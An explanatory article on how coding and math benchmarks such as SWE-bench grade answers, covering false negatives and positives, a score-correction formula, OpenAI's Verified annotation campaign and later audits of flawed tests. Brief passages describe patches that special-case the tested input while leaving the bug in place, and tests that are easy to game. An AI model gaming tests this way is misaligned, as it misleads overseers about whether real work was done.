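# Grader and test errors in coding and math benchmarks

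## How coding and math benchmarks decide that an answer is right

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems plus a procedure for marking the responses. The score is the share of problems marked as solved. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers take them as measurements of its ability. Having experts read thousands of responses for every new model would be far too expensive, so a program does most of the marking. For a coding problem, the program runs tests on the model's code. For a math problem, it compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Developers also use these programs to train models, with the verdict on each response serving as the reward, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

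Between 2024 and 2026, researchers who audited the main benchmarks found tests that reject working code or accept broken code. They also found answer checkers that fail to recognize when two expressions are equal, and stored answers that are wrong. How much these errors matter depends on the details of the grading.

### From bug report to verdict

The best-known procedure for code comes from *SWE-bench* (2023) by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss their projects. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an *issue*, and a developer who has a solution opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and also edited test files,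 then ran the code of each and kept 2,294 as tasks.

One of these tasks, django-11099, comes from a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Grosse reported the bug in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checked each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Grosse proposed the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The developer who took up the issue used `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, which behaves the same way here.

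To turn such a history into a task, the SWE-bench scripts first record the state of the project just before the pull request, which is the snapshot the model will work on. Then they split the pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch. All other changes become the *gold patch*, the human-written fix that serves as the reference solution. For django-11099, the gold patch only replaces the pattern in each of two validators, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names.

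Next the scripts run the tests twice, once with only the test patch applied to the snapshot and once with the gold patch added. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are *fail-to-pass* tests, and a task needs at least one of them to enter the benchmark. Tests that pass both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which catch fixes that break something else.

In Django 6.0.3, for example, the ASCII validator test in *test_validators.py* contains three names that Django must accept, such as "jean-marc", and five that it must refuse, including "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The test fails on the old code, which accepts that last name, and passes with the new pattern. The same file also tests password rules, such as the minimum length. A username fix should not change those rules, so tests like these serve as pass-to-pass tests.

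The model gets the issue text and the snapshot. It does not see the tests, which is why people call them hidden tests, or the gold patch. It edits the code, and its edits form its own patch. To grade the patch, the evaluation script:

1. restores a clean copy of the snapshot and installs it;
2. applies the test patch, then the model's patch, with one attempt at automatic repair if the patch file is malformed;
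3. runs the tests and looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the log.

All of them must pass. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so whether the bug counts as fixed typically depends on a single test.

The script never compares the model's patch with the gold patch. Grosse's `\A` version and the merged `^` version differ as text but get the same verdict because the tests check behavior. A major advantage of grading by tests is that the model can solve the problem its own way, as long as the tests check only behavior.

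### Grading a math answer

Math benchmarks usually ask for a final answer, such as a number or a formula, and store one *reference answer* per problem. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes an *answer checker* as a program that works in three steps. It extracts the final answer from the model's text, removes differences in notation that don't affect the meaning, and compares the result with the reference answer under some rule for what counts as equal. Some benchmarks replace the rules with a *model judge*, a language model that reads the response and decides whether it matches the reference.

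Comparing answers is the hard part because the same number can be written in many ways. For example, 1/2 equals 0.5, but a checker that compares strings of characters may treat them as different (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*).

Neither type of math grader, used this way, checks the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right number through a faulty argument gets full credit. Whether that is a grading error depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and Gupta and Joshi note that this is usually just whether the final answer is correct.

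### Two kinds of error

A *false negative* is a correct answer or patch that the grader marks wrong, and a *false positive* is a wrong one that the grader marks right. "Positive" here means that the response passed.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical cases for code. A test that calls a private helper function not mentioned in the issue produces false negatives, because a good fix may not contain a function of that name. A patch that handles the reported case but breaks neighboring code that no test covers is a false positive.

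The Django task could go wrong in both ways. If its test had compared the pattern character by character with the merged one, Grosse's own proposal would have failed. Now suppose a model replaces `$` with `\Z` but also switches on Python's MULTILINE option, which lets `^` match after any line break. Django would then accept names that *begin* with a line break, which the old code rejected. The patch would still pass, because it would handle every name in the current test file correctly. This gap is minor. A reviewer pointed out at the time that the tests did not cover a leading line break, and the file still contains no name that begins with one.

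Both definitions depend on what "correct" means. For code, Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the task text describes it and breaks no existing behavior. By this standard, a test can be reasonable for the project and still be a bad grader. For example, if the maintainers agreed on the exact wording of an error message, a test for that wording preserves their decision, but a model that never saw the discussion can only guess the wording. A test can still fairly require a naming convention that anyone could infer from the surrounding code.

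Errors enter at four places. One is the task text, which may leave out something the grader requires. SWE-bench's design makes such omissions likely because a user writes the issue before the fix exists, and a developer writes the tests for a particular fix, often after a discussion that is not included in the model's input.

Another source of error is the standard itself, meaning the tests or the reference answer. Tests can be too strict or too lenient. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects correct answers and accepts those that repeat its mistake.

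The comparison can also fail when the task and the reference answer are both correct. For example, a grader may reject 0.5 because the reference is 1/2. This mainly affects math benchmarks, because code graders only check which tests passed.

The result also depends on the test environment. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, listed overly specific tests, vague issue texts and unreliable setup as the three main faults of the original benchmark. A wrong Python version or operating system can make a test fail even when the patch is correct. Similarly, the program that compares answers in a math benchmark can crash or run out of time and return no verdict.

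### Why the admission check misses both errors

Before admitting a task, benchmark builders usually check its tests with the double run described above, in which the original code must fail and the gold patch must pass. Builders of training collections use this check too. *Skywork-SWE* (2025), for instance, used the two runs, under the names "empty test" and "gold test", to cut 23,389 candidate tasks to 10,169.

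The check is useful because it removes tasks whose environment is broken or whose tests have nothing to do with the fix. But it tries the tests on only two versions of the code. A test that accepted only an exact copy of the gold patch would pass the check, yet it would reject every other correct fix. A test that accepted any code that differs from the original would also pass, yet it would accept nearly every wrong patch. Real tests lie somewhere between these extremes, and the check can't be used to determine where. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the check shows that a model can earn the reward, but not whether every correct fix earns it or whether only correct fixes do.

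The only way to find out whether tests judge other patches correctly is to run them on more patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this, though with tests written by models. Twelve coding-agent configurations wrote tests for 619 tasks, and the tests were run on the buggy code, the gold patch and 82,579 other patches that agents had produced. The best configuration's tests met the admission condition, which covers only the runs on the buggy code and the gold patch, on 59.29% of tasks. They also gave the right verdict on every other patch on only 9.21% of tasks, or about one in six of those that met the condition.

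That standard is harsh, since a task has about 133 patches on average and a test fails if it misjudges one of them. The verdicts counted as right come from the benchmarks' official tests, which can also be wrong, although Lu and colleagues first removed tasks whose tests looked faulty. The figures cover model-written tests, so they don't give an error rate for the developer-written tests in SWE-bench. They do show that passing the double run is weak evidence that a test will judge other patches correctly.

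One of their cases shows both errors. The task was to fix a bug that stopped Caddy, a web server, from starting when a user gave it several default addresses. A model-written test correctly failed on the buggy code and passed on the gold patch. But it did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error message for an empty setting, so it rejected a correct patch. Across all patches for the task, it accepted 49.1% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones. The issue text doesn't specify the order of the addresses or how to handle an empty setting, so even the official labels are debatable for this task.

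Jimenez and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. They dropped tasks whose first test run showed errors typical of a missing function or module, because a model cannot guess a name that the developer made up. This filter catches only one of the ways a test can require more than the task specifies.

Reading the tests is a more thorough check, but it finds overly strict tests more easily than overly lenient ones. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) argues that a reviewer who has only the issue, the tests and the gold patch can find tests that require more than the issue states, but cannot find tests that check too little. The second claim is a bit too strong, since a careful reader may notice a requirement that no test covers. Still, noticing an odd requirement in a test is much easier than imagining an incorrect patch that would pass. Most quality filters for coding tasks have relied on reading.

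### What the errors do to a score

Let s be the model's true accuracy, n the false-negative rate (the share of correct responses that the grader marks wrong) and p the false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses that it marks right). A response can pass in two ways: it is correct and the grader accepts it, or it is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. So on average:

observed score = s(1 − n) + (1 − s)p

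In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction based on this relation for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the relation to model judges. The relation also holds for tests and answer checkers.

Take a grader with n = 0.10 and p = 0.05. A model with a true accuracy of 80% gets 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 points from correct responses and 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 point from wrong ones, so it scores 73%. The same sum for other models gives:

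| True accuracy | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

The formula multiplies every true gap between models by 1 − n − p, here 0.85, so the 10-point gap between the models at 80% and 90% shrinks to 8.5 points.

The weak model in the table scores too high and the strong ones score too low. Lee and colleagues show that scores change from too high to too low at a true accuracy of p/(n + p), which is one third in this example. This happens because a weak model produces many wrong responses that the grader can accept by mistake, while a strong model produces many correct ones that it can reject. As models improve, false negatives therefore come to cause most of the error in the score, even if the grader never changes.

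If n and p are known, the true accuracy is (observed score − p)/(1 − n − p). For the first model, this gives (0.73 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.80. In practice, one has to estimate both rates from a sample that people have marked by hand. The rate n is different from the share of flawed tasks in a benchmark, because a task with an overly strict test may still accept many correct patches. The two are easy to confuse when reading audits.

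The last row of the table implies a *score ceiling*, the highest score a model can reach by correct work alone when some items reject correct work. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and in 50 of them the tests require a detail that no one could get from the task text or the code. A flawless programmer would pass the other 450 and score 90%. When scores stall near the ceiling, errors in the benchmark may be the cause more than the models' limitations.

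A model can still score above the ceiling through luck, false positives or prior exposure to the hidden details. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the task text did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a particular Django release. This is an example of *contamination*, which is exposure to a benchmark's problems or solutions during training.

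A model that has seen the material has a lower false-negative rate than an equally able one that hasn't. This violates an assumption made when comparing models with the simple formula, that the false-negative rate n and the false-positive rate p are the same for every model, so the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Under that assumption, errors shrink the gaps between models' scores but keep their order, as long as n + p is below 1. If the rates differ between models, the order can change. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 85% but a false-negative rate of 18%, perhaps because it tends to produce unusual solutions. With p still at 5%, it scores 70.5%, below the first model's 73%, even though its true accuracy is 5 points higher.

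A judge's error rates can differ from one model's answers to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well a model judge, Mistral Large, marked two small models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The factor 1 − n − p was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, so the verdicts on Gemma's answers were nearly useless. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher, with a confidence interval that made the result look reliable.

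## SWE-bench and the making of its human-checked Verified subset

OpenAI encountered SWE-bench's false negatives in 2024, when it wanted to use the benchmark as a safety test. The company measures how much software work a model can do on its own under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. A grader that rejects correct patches is especially bad in a safety test because it makes a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is. In early August 2024 the best agents solved only 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI had found tasks that seemed impossible. It re-examined the benchmark with Jimenez, Yang and colleagues.

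Of the three faults they named, only the unreliable environments had a technical fix. The original scripts set up each task with conda, a program that installs Python packages, and results varied with the user's platform and settings. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) describes a replacement that runs each task in its own Docker container, a package that holds the code and the exact software it needs. With it, 2,289 of the 2,294 gold patches pass consistently. Other users still have trouble running some tasks. The research institute Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks, some because their tests need network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

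A container can't repair a vague issue or a test that demands too much. To find those, people had to read the tasks.

### The scikit-learn task

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is scikit-learn-14520, which comes from a Python library for machine learning. The issue, titled "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer", concerns a class that turns texts into rows of numbers. One of its methods accepts a `copy` argument but always uses `copy=False`, whatever value the caller passes. The user who filed the issue links to the two relevant lines, asks "Is there anything I am missing?" and adds nothing else.

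A programmer could reasonably make the argument work with a one-line change, or decide that the behavior is intended and correct the documentation. The maintainers instead *deprecated* the argument, so it stays for now but triggers a warning that it will be removed. The hidden test calls the method with `copy=True` and expects a DeprecationWarning with the text "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", plus a second sentence announcing the end of support in version 0.24.

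So a model has to guess that the maintainers wanted a deprecation, which isn't mentioned in the issue, and then match their wording. It might infer the version numbers from the project's conventions, but it could hardly infer the phrase "param is unused", which the developers chose while discussing the pull request. OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible.

The task still passed SWE-bench's double run, because the old code raises no warning and the gold patch raises the right one.

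### The annotation campaign

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience read 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Before starting, each developer had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labeled. The developers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they got time to study them. Each task went to three developers, who labeled it separately. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimate that the labeling took about 2,265 hours.

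OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* describes the procedure. Annotators first familiarized themselves with the pull request and the relevant code. They then rated the issue using only its main text, without following external links or reading the discussion below it. They had to imagine an experienced engineer who had this text and the code but couldn't ask anyone for clarification. After that, they studied the test patch alongside the gold patch and rated the tests. Each rating used a scale from 0 to 3 and required a written explanation.

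| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | Some blanks, but there is a sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass; unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | Vague, so that it is unclear what would count as a solution | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

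The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as a sample case, with severity 2 for its issue and 3 for its tests.

For each rating, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three annotators' labels. It removed a task if either final rating was 2 or higher, or if an annotator reported another major problem, so a single annotator could cause a task to be removed. A rating of 1 was not enough, so a test that rejects unusual but correct solutions could stay in the benchmark.

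The annotators flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks as underspecified and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. These flags, together with other problems, removed 68.3% of the sample. The two flag rates add up to 99.4%, which is 31.1 points more than the share removed, so at least 31% of the sampled tasks must have received both flags. This overlap is not surprising, because when a test requires a detail that the issue omits, one can blame either the issue or the test.

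About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI selected 500 of them, keeping as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random. It published this set as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

### How many of the removed tasks were sound

The 68.3% overstates the share of SWE-bench tasks that are broken, because the worst-label rule discards a task if any of its three annotators flags it. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags 15% of sound tasks, independently of the others. The chance that all three pass a sound task is then 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, so the rule discards about 39% of sound tasks. A majority vote would discard only about 6%.

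The worst-label rule lets few flawed tasks through. Suppose half of 1,000 tasks are flawed and each annotator also catches 70% of the flawed ones. The rule would keep 307 sound tasks and about 14 flawed ones, so 4% of the final set would be flawed. A majority vote would keep 470 sound tasks but also 108 flawed ones, or 19% of the set. For a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, the worst-label rule seems better, though OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably overzealous. In this example it removes 68% of all tasks, about the same share as OpenAI removed, even though only half are flawed. The rates are invented, and many others would give the same share removed.

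The annotators often disagreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reused their labels to build a dataset of unanimous judgments, with 61 tasks that all three annotators considered underspecified and 321 whose tests all three considered inadequate. By comparison, about 650 tasks were flagged as underspecified by at least one annotator, and about 1,040 were flagged for inadequate tests. For roughly nine in ten of the tasks flagged as underspecified, at least one other annotator thought the issue text was good enough.

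The labels still contain information. If each annotator had flagged 15% of the issue texts at random, about 39% of tasks would have received at least one flag, almost exactly the actual share. Only about six tasks would have received three flags, but 61 actually did.

Oliva and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They found 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the issue texts (0.21 in another passage), while a common minimum for trustworthy labels is about 0.67. They also applied the same rubric themselves to 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym. Seven researchers spent seven weeks and about 882 hours on this and met at least weekly to discuss conflicts, but their agreement never reached the minimum either. Given that effort, they probably disagreed because people differ on how much a good engineer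 should be able to infer from a bug report, not because they were careless. Familiarity with the code also mattered, as agreement on the tests was lowest in the week when they labeled SQLGlot, a project they did not know well.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which reviewed tasks in seven other programming languages, removed a much smaller share of them. It followed OpenAI's guidelines, with two annotators per task and a separate quality team, and kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, about two thirds. The projects and exact criteria also differed, so the number of annotators explains at most part of the gap.

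Taking the worst of three labels doesn't help when all three annotators miss the same problem. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers removed 148 of the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted, mainly because the tests require an exact error message that the issue does not give. OpenAI's instructions had named error messages as a common source of trouble, and the annotators did flag the Django task django-15869 for requiring the exact text of a deprecation warning.

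The figure of 148 is probably too high, though. One of the examples is a Django test that expects the message "argument bar: invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's standard argument parser writes that message, so a correct fix would print it without the solver having to guess the wording. The annotators may well have been right to accept this test, but later audits of the 500 tasks confirmed that they missed some overly strict tests.

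### Whether the subset is merely easier

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the Verified subset. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 80.6% on Verified, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard.

GPT-4o got its 33.2% with Agentless, a *scaffold*, which is the program around a model that gives it prompts and tools. Agentless leads the model through fixed steps of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the patch. The paper that introduced it, *Agentless* (2024), also classified the problems in SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, and removed the faulty ones. The choice of scaffold makes a big difference. Brand and Denain point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that GPT-4o solved only 23% of Verified with another scaffold, SWE-agent.

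The two GPT-4o scores also allow a rough estimate of how the model did on the removed tasks. If 31.7% of the benchmark survives the screening and the model solves 33.2% of that part, the surviving tasks contribute 10.5 of the original 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed 68.3%, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of those tasks. Some of these successes may be wrong patches that passed the tests or answers memorized in training, but a number of the removed tasks were probably solvable, as one would expect from the worst-label rule.

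The Verified subset has a smaller share of difficult tasks than the original benchmark, which could explain why the score doubled. Annotators estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, but only 45 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 9%, are in that group, even though OpenAI favored long tasks when it selected the 500. By its figures, about 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Tasks whose tests were rejected also had larger gold patches, averaging 78 changed lines in the dataset of unanimous labels, compared with 14 for tasks whose tests were accepted.

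However, the removal of long tasks explains only a small part of GPT-4o's jump from 16% to 33.2%. If GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks over an hour, its 16% score would imply a 20.6% success rate on the 77.8% of tasks under an hour. Raising the share of these shorter tasks to 91% would increase the score only to 18.7%. This calculation leaves out any shift among the shorter tasks, for example toward fixes of less than 15 minutes, which make up 39% of Verified.

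OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty band to test whether scores were higher on Verified only because it has a larger share of easy tasks. If so, models should do no better on its 15-minute fixes than on those in the original benchmark. OpenAI saw roughly this pattern for SWE-bench Lite, whose makers had selected easier tasks on purpose. On Verified, however, the average score of the tested scaffolds rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

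This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But scores within a difficulty band would rise whether the annotators had removed impossible tasks or just the harder ones in that band. The scores can't distinguish these cases, partly because of how the annotators rated difficulty. When an issue was too ambiguous to solve, OpenAI told them to assume that someone had clarified it and to estimate the time from there. A five-minute change with a baffling description therefore counts as easy. A model might fail it because nobody could have inferred the missing information, or because the model is bad at working out what users mean, which is a real part of software engineering.

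The time estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain cite a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the band below 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code. The bands do reflect the size of the job to some extent, since gold patches change 5 lines on average in the lowest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the band from one to four hours.

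Flaws and difficulty are hard to separate. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which looks for overly strict tests among the 500 tasks, flags 13% of tasks that take under 15 minutes, 25% of those that take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 58% of the longer ones. Larger changes involve more details that a test can check too strictly. Longer tasks are also harder even when they aren't flagged. The average success rate of 30 leading submissions on unflagged tasks falls from 93% in the shortest time band to 68% in the longest. Removing flawed tasks will therefore remove many difficult ones too, whatever the intention. A better way to separate flaws from difficulty would be to add the missing details to the removed tasks and see whether the same models can then solve them.

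The subset would cover a narrower kind of work than the original even if every removed task had been impossible. Brand and Denain note that the screening favors clearly written issues with well-defined solutions, whereas engineers often get vague requests and have to ask around or rely on experience.

### What the annotators were not asked

Under the heading "False Negatives", OpenAI asked annotators to rate whether all reasonable solutions should pass the tests, but no rating question covered whether wrong solutions would fail. The description of severity 3 includes the word "broad", but OpenAI did not instruct annotators to think of an incomplete or harmful patch and check it against the tests. Annotators who noticed such a gap anyway could answer yes to a general question about other major issues and explain the problem in a free-text field. OpenAI mentions tests that are easy to game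 as something to report there.

One of OpenAI's examples of a good task comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, in which the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test checks only that expression. An annotator gave it severity 0 and wrote that it would cover all possible solutions. This is a sensible answer to the rubric's question, because any real fix should pass. But a patch that handles this expression as a special case and leaves the bug in place for others would also pass.

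The annotators checked only whether the tests were too strict, but later descriptions are less clear about this. Oliva and colleagues and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* both call the rating "test coverage", which sounds like a measure of how much behavior the tests check. According to the SWE-bench website, annotators made sure the test patches "are correct".

The campaign aimed to lower the false-negative rate n in the score formula and did little about the false-positive rate p. It may even have raised p, because a test that checks very little rejects hardly any correct solutions and so rates well under this rubric, while a thorough test gives annotators more to object to.

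## Correct fixes that SWE-bench Verified still rejects

In the six months before February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

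OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model. In 35.5% (49 tasks), the tests were "narrow", OpenAI's term for tests that enforce implementation details the issue does not state. In another 18.8% (26 tasks), the tests were "wide", meaning that they checked functionality the issue does not mention. The other 5.1% (7 tasks) had miscellaneous faults. Three annotators had approved each of these tasks in 2024.

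### A missing function name and two missing issues

OpenAI gives pylint-4551 as its example of an overly strict test. Pylint checks Python code and comes with pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for an argument marked as a string.

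The developer who solved this put part of the solution into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model's patch reads the type hints correctly in a function with a different name, Python raises an import error when it loads the test file and runs none of its tests. Missing tests count as failures, so the patch fails even the tests in that file that are unrelated to `get_annotation`. SWE-bench's filter for made-up names didn't catch this task.

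The "wide" example, sympy-18199, concerns the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers `x` whose `n`th power leaves the same remainder as `a` when divided by `p`. If `p` divides `a`, that remainder is 0, so `x = 0` is always a solution. According to the issue, the function omits this solution, for instance in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. A fix only has to check whether `p` divides `a` and, if so, add 0 to the results.

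However, the pull request closed three issues about `nthroot_mod`, and according to its summary, the function now supports composite moduli (non-prime values of p). The task text contains only one of the three issues, but the tests cover all of them. OpenAI often saw models implement the described fix correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. On pylint-4551 a model might happen to choose the right function name, but here it would have to fix two issues that aren't in the task text.

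### A share of 138 tasks, not of 500

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. It did not audit the other 362. A February 2026 news article, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, incorrectly gave 59.4% as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark.

The rate is probably much lower among those 362 tasks, which o3 passes consistently. Tasks entered the sample because o3 kept failing them, and a model may fail because a test rejects correct fixes. Some of the 362 may also have overly strict tests, but either those tests accept the most natural fix or o3 had information about what they required.

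If the tests for the 82 tasks reject every correct fix and the tests for the other 418 reject none, a flawless model would score 418/500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was only 2.7 points, or about 14 tasks, below this rough ceiling, which suggests that the best models had almost run out of tasks they could solve with correct fixes.

The true ceiling could be higher or lower. If a correct fix passes a flawed test one time in four, the ceiling is (418 + 0.25 × 82)/500, or 87.7%, and if it passes half the time, the ceiling is 91.8%. The ceiling would fall by one percentage point for every five of the 362 unaudited tasks that reject all correct fixes.

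GPT-5.2 also solved 31 almost impossible tasks, so the models' successes weren't limited to sound tasks. In a separate run for Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 379 tasks (75.8%). If those included the same 31, and all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks, then it solved 348 of the other 418 and failed 70. More than half of its 121 failures would then be on tasks with no known flaw. The two runs differ, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests faulty tests explain less of the slowdown than the ceiling seems to imply.

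### Doubts about the audit

OpenAI does not say how many of the 64 runs o3 had to pass for the audit to count a task as consistently solved. It also does not list the 82 tasks or report how often the engineers agreed. With six reviewers per task, false alarms are likely. If each reviewer wrongly flags 15% of sound tasks, as in the earlier example of the 2024 annotators, 62% of sound tasks get at least one flag. The result therefore depends heavily on how critically the second team checked the flags.

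Choosing tasks that o3 failed also hides false positives. When a test accepts wrong patches, o3 tends to pass it, so the task is left out of the sample.

OpenAI also competes on this benchmark. The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source models. But OpenAI had created the Verified subset itself, and it reported that it first noticed contamination in its own models. Anyone can also look up the pull requests behind pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 and see the mismatch. (OpenAI's advice to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead, which it later withdrew, is a separate matter.)

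### Other counts of flawed tasks

An earlier audit found fewer flaws. In June 2025, Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the figure rises to 10%. Epoch AI, which published their analysis, still estimates an error rate of 5–10%, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

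Brand and Denain were strict because they wanted an upper bound on the error rate. They counted one task as invalid because its issue reports a failure with negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes, though many engineers would expect a good fix to handle both. They say the error rate could be closer to 5% by a looser standard.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, avoided the selection problem by reading all 500 tasks, together with the discussions around each issue and pull request. In 68 of them, or 13.6%, the pull request does not match the issue. This figure does not confirm OpenAI's 16.4%, because the two measure different things. The largest group is 30 tasks whose pull request was itself defective. In sympy-13852, for example, the gold patch fixed the reported bug but caused random test failures, so the developers needed a follow-up fix. Tests from a defective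 pull request may require buggy behavior, but they may also accept a correct patch.

The groups that matter most for false negatives are smaller:

- In 22 tasks, the pull request does more than the issue asks. In 12 of these it resolves several issues while the task text gives only one, as in sympy-18199.
- In 18 tasks, people added to or changed the request in a later discussion that the model does not see.
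- In one task, astropy-13033, the test requires the exact wording of an error message.

Between 35 and 41 tasks, or 7–8% of the benchmark, have at least one of these three problems. The total is a range because a task can belong to several groups.

Wang and colleagues found only one task whose tests require an exact value that the issue doesn't state, which is surprisingly few. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes another, django-16667, in which a date field crashes when someone enters a huge year. The issue calls only for the crash to be fixed, but the test requires the exact string "0-0-0". Wang and colleagues compared mainly the written descriptions of issues and pull requests, so they could easily have missed details that appear only in the tests. Many of their 68 tasks are probably graded fairly, and they probably missed many others with unfair tests.

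Their results do support OpenAI's suspicion about the hardest tasks. Of the 34 tasks that none of the 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Wang and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. When they left out the 68 tasks, 84 of the 131 agents changed rank, mostly by one or two places.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports the highest count, flagging 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). It flags a task only if two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both judge from the issue and its tests that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On 206 tasks with known labels, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

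This study also checked its flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests so that they no longer enforced details the issue doesn't specify. The new tests still had to fail on the original code and pass on both the gold patch and the patches that had passed before. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed. The 32-point difference between the two groups is better evidence of overly strict tests than the 61% alone, though its confidence interval is wide, from 14 to 50 points.

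In one flagged task, pylint-4661, the test contradicts the issue. A user asks Pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that puts such files in `~/.local/share/`, but the test requires the cache directory. None of the 30 best submissions passed the original test, but all 30 passed the loosened version.

If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. These gains are upper bounds, because a patch can be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. For example, the loosened Pylint test would accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue does not support.

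| Audit | Tasks examined | Tasks with a problem | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five leading submissions failed | 14 | 5–10%, extrapolated |
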